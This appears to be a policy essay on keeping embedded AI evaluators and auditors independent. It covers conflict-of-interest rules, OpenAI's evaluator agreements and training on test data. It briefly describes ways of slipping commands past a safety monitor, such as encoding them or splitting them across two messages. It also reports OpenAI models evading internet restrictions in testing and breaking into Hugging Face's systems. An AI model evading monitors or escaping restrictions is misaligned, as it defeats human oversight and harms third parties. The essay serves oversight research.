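The strictest rule, Article 31 of the European Union's AI Act, covers notified bodies, the organisations that national authorities approve to check certain high-risk AI systems against the law. A notified body and its staff may not be directly involved in designing or developing such systems. They also may not do anything that could compromise their independent judgment, which applies in particular to consultancy.

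However, notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude in their own right. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable of these models. Its signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for the leading developers. They want "strict boundaries between assurance work and non-assurance work" such as consulting, and restrictions on the other services an auditor may sell. They don't specify which services, or whether using a separate team within the same firm would be enough separation. But they expect audit reports to include recommendations, so an auditor could tell a company what to fix without taking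 a contract to fix it.

They also want auditors not to depend on any one client for much of their income. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which is hard to meet when there are so few leading AI companies. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million from each of five developers, so each provides 20% of its income. If it also earns $5 million by advising hospitals and banks, each developer's share falls to 10%. So although consulting for the developers it assesses makes an evaluator less independent, other consulting can have the opposite effect.

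The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, addresses the problem by restricting commercial ties. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), covers evaluators who work inside AI companies and was signed by more than 100 people. Under its conditions, an evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business" with the company and may not accept payment that depends on its findings. The letter does not address whether evaluators may recommend fixes. Free advice would satisfy its conditions, and a small contract might too. An evaluator paid $2 million for an assessment and $50,000 for redesigning a monitor could argue that the second sum was not significant, even though it would later have to judge its own design.

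The Forum had already published a longer standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues credit it with requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes an item from the AEF-1 checklist about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". That item should reveal someone advising the company during the assessment, but not someone whose consulting contract ended the month before.

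Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or refute developers' specific safety claims. If a company claims that its monitor catches 95% of attempts to switch off logging, for example, the evaluator makes such attempts and might report that the monitor caught 80%. The company learns that it has a problem, but the evaluator doesn't have to design the solution. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, published its own conflict-of-interest policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo refuses pay that depends on an evaluation's outcome and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation, but the policy has no rule on advising the company.

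In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors could therefore be hired before the standards are final. A company might ask its auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then check the company against rules it had helped draft.

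The Accord has also raised the question of who checks the auditors, which Desai (2026) discusses in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, the US regulator of financial auditors. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

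### The case for letting evaluators advise

An evaluator who finds a fault early can get it fixed before it does damage. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, had one staff member spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR would have been unreasonable to keep quiet about them to preserve its independence.

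Early involvement also matters because some failures occur long before a model is released. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

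Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside companies continuously, with access similar to that of employees who do comparable work. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, including any recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would publish its plans for adopting the recommendations, and the evaluators would test whether the fixes held. The same people could therefore find a fault, recommend a remedy and judge the result. The company would still decide what to change, and accountants may propose corrections during an audit on the same condition.

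This arrangement is reasonable, but the evaluator may overlook weaknesses that its own advice doesn't address. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a monitor misses commands written in a simple code, and recommends decoding all text before the monitor reads it. The company does so, the evaluator's coded commands no longer get through, and the evaluator can truthfully report that the fix works. But it may never think to try splitting a command across two messages, because it has been focused on codes. A report with no outstanding recommendations shows only that the company has followed the advice, but readers may take it to mean that the monitor is sound.

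A second evaluator who had not seen the first one's recommendations could retest the monitor. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations, though its aim is to bring in different viewpoints and expertise. Having one of them check fixes that another recommended would cost little more.

### The embedded assessments at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, and it says these agreements fulfill its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

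The agreement with Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, comes closest to coaching. Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, "who will use their findings to make safety improvements", though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. If Goodfire later reported that a training run had gone well, it could be vouching for a run it had helped correct.

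Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out the terms. Transluce staff get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

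Transluce will share its "independent insights" with OpenAI and the public, and the two organisations plan a fuller assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests in early 2027. If OpenAI has improved the tests on Transluce's advice by then, Transluce will be assessing the results of its own advice. A ban on significant commercial business would not prevent this, because neither organisation is paying the other. Publishing the original advice alongside the later assessment would at least let readers see where the two overlap.

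METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It recently helped to stress-test OpenAI's monitors and has a preliminary agreement to assess them again. A repeat test is a good way to learn whether a company has fixed the weaknesses an evaluator found. But it is weaker evidence about the monitors as a whole if the evaluator mostly tries the same kinds of attack.

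Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of the claims they will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. Apollo has previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent such behaviour. This is a mild case of self-review, because Apollo tested the methods rather than designing them, but it may now find it harder to notice a weakness that its earlier tests missed. Its strongest protection is the right to publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

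### Training on the evaluators' tests

Brundage and colleagues give the clearest rule on training. They want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's tests or the models' answers unless the evaluator has expressly agreed. The Forum's letter does not mention the subject.

An example shows the reason for the rule. Suppose an evaluator tries 200 ways of hiding a forbidden action from a monitor, and the monitor misses 60 of them, or 30%. The company then trains the monitor on all 200 examples, and it catches every one. On 200 new examples of the same difficulty, it misses 40, or 20%. The training has reduced the failure rate by 10 percentage points, but the old test shows a reduction of 30. Anthropic saw a more extreme version of this when training on cases like those in a test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

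Yet a complete ban would waste useful examples. The company in this case did get a better monitor, and the requirement for consent still allows that. An evaluator could choose 100 of the 200 examples at random, give them to the company for training, and keep the other 100 for the next test. If most of the 200 use the same few tricks, though, the retest will still overstate how well the monitor works, so the evaluator also needs some new kinds of attack.

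Brundage and colleagues also suggest adding canary data, distinctive pieces of text that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test. This works best against careless copying, because a company that rewrites the examples before training on them may remove the canaries while the model still learns what the examples teach.

An evaluator working inside a company has a harder time keeping its tests secret, because it may run them on the company's equipment. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, and they may bring some of their own tests. Transluce's published terms don't state whether OpenAI may keep those tests or train on them. Most of the tests under review belong to OpenAI, so a rule requiring the evaluator's consent would not protect them.

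On the other hand, an evaluator who can see a model's training data could search it for leaked test questions or close copies of them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo see relevant training data. An evaluator who can only send questions to the finished model has to guess from its answers whether test questions leaked.

### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the Forum in two blog posts, doubts that its members are independent enough. In the first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he traces how people move between AI companies, charities and evaluators, and how investors in the companies also fund charities that support the evaluators. He asks how the public would react if oil companies and their evaluators had the same ties. The question about trust is fair, but shared funding does not show that any particular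 assessment was wrong.

People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In his second post, he argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. The employment question doesn't cover past consulting, recent jobs or pending job offers. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

In one of his examples, a researcher advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the published safety documentation for its GPT-4o model. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health. The two subjects differ, so the researcher was not necessarily reviewing the earlier advice. Readers would still want to know about the OpenAI work, but asking about simultaneous employment wouldn't reveal it.

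In another case, someone who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the answer to the checklist's employment question was still "No". Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about them. The problem was more a badly worded question than an attempt to hide a conflict.

Closing these gaps completely could exclude many of the people who understand the systems. Brundage and colleagues support cooling-off periods for staff who move between companies and auditors, but acknowledge that the pool of experts is small. Where a long wait is impractical, they would let recent employees work on a narrow technical part of an audit without leading it. The same compromise could work for former advisers if someone else judged the safeguards they had advised on.

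Bak-Coleman's hardest objection is that an evaluator that wants future access has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the evaluator takes no money and none of its staff want to work there. For example, Transluce's fuller assessment in 2027 depends on terms it has yet to settle with OpenAI. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. That would protect an evaluator's income, but the company would still control access unless a law or a binding contract required it to let the evaluator back in.
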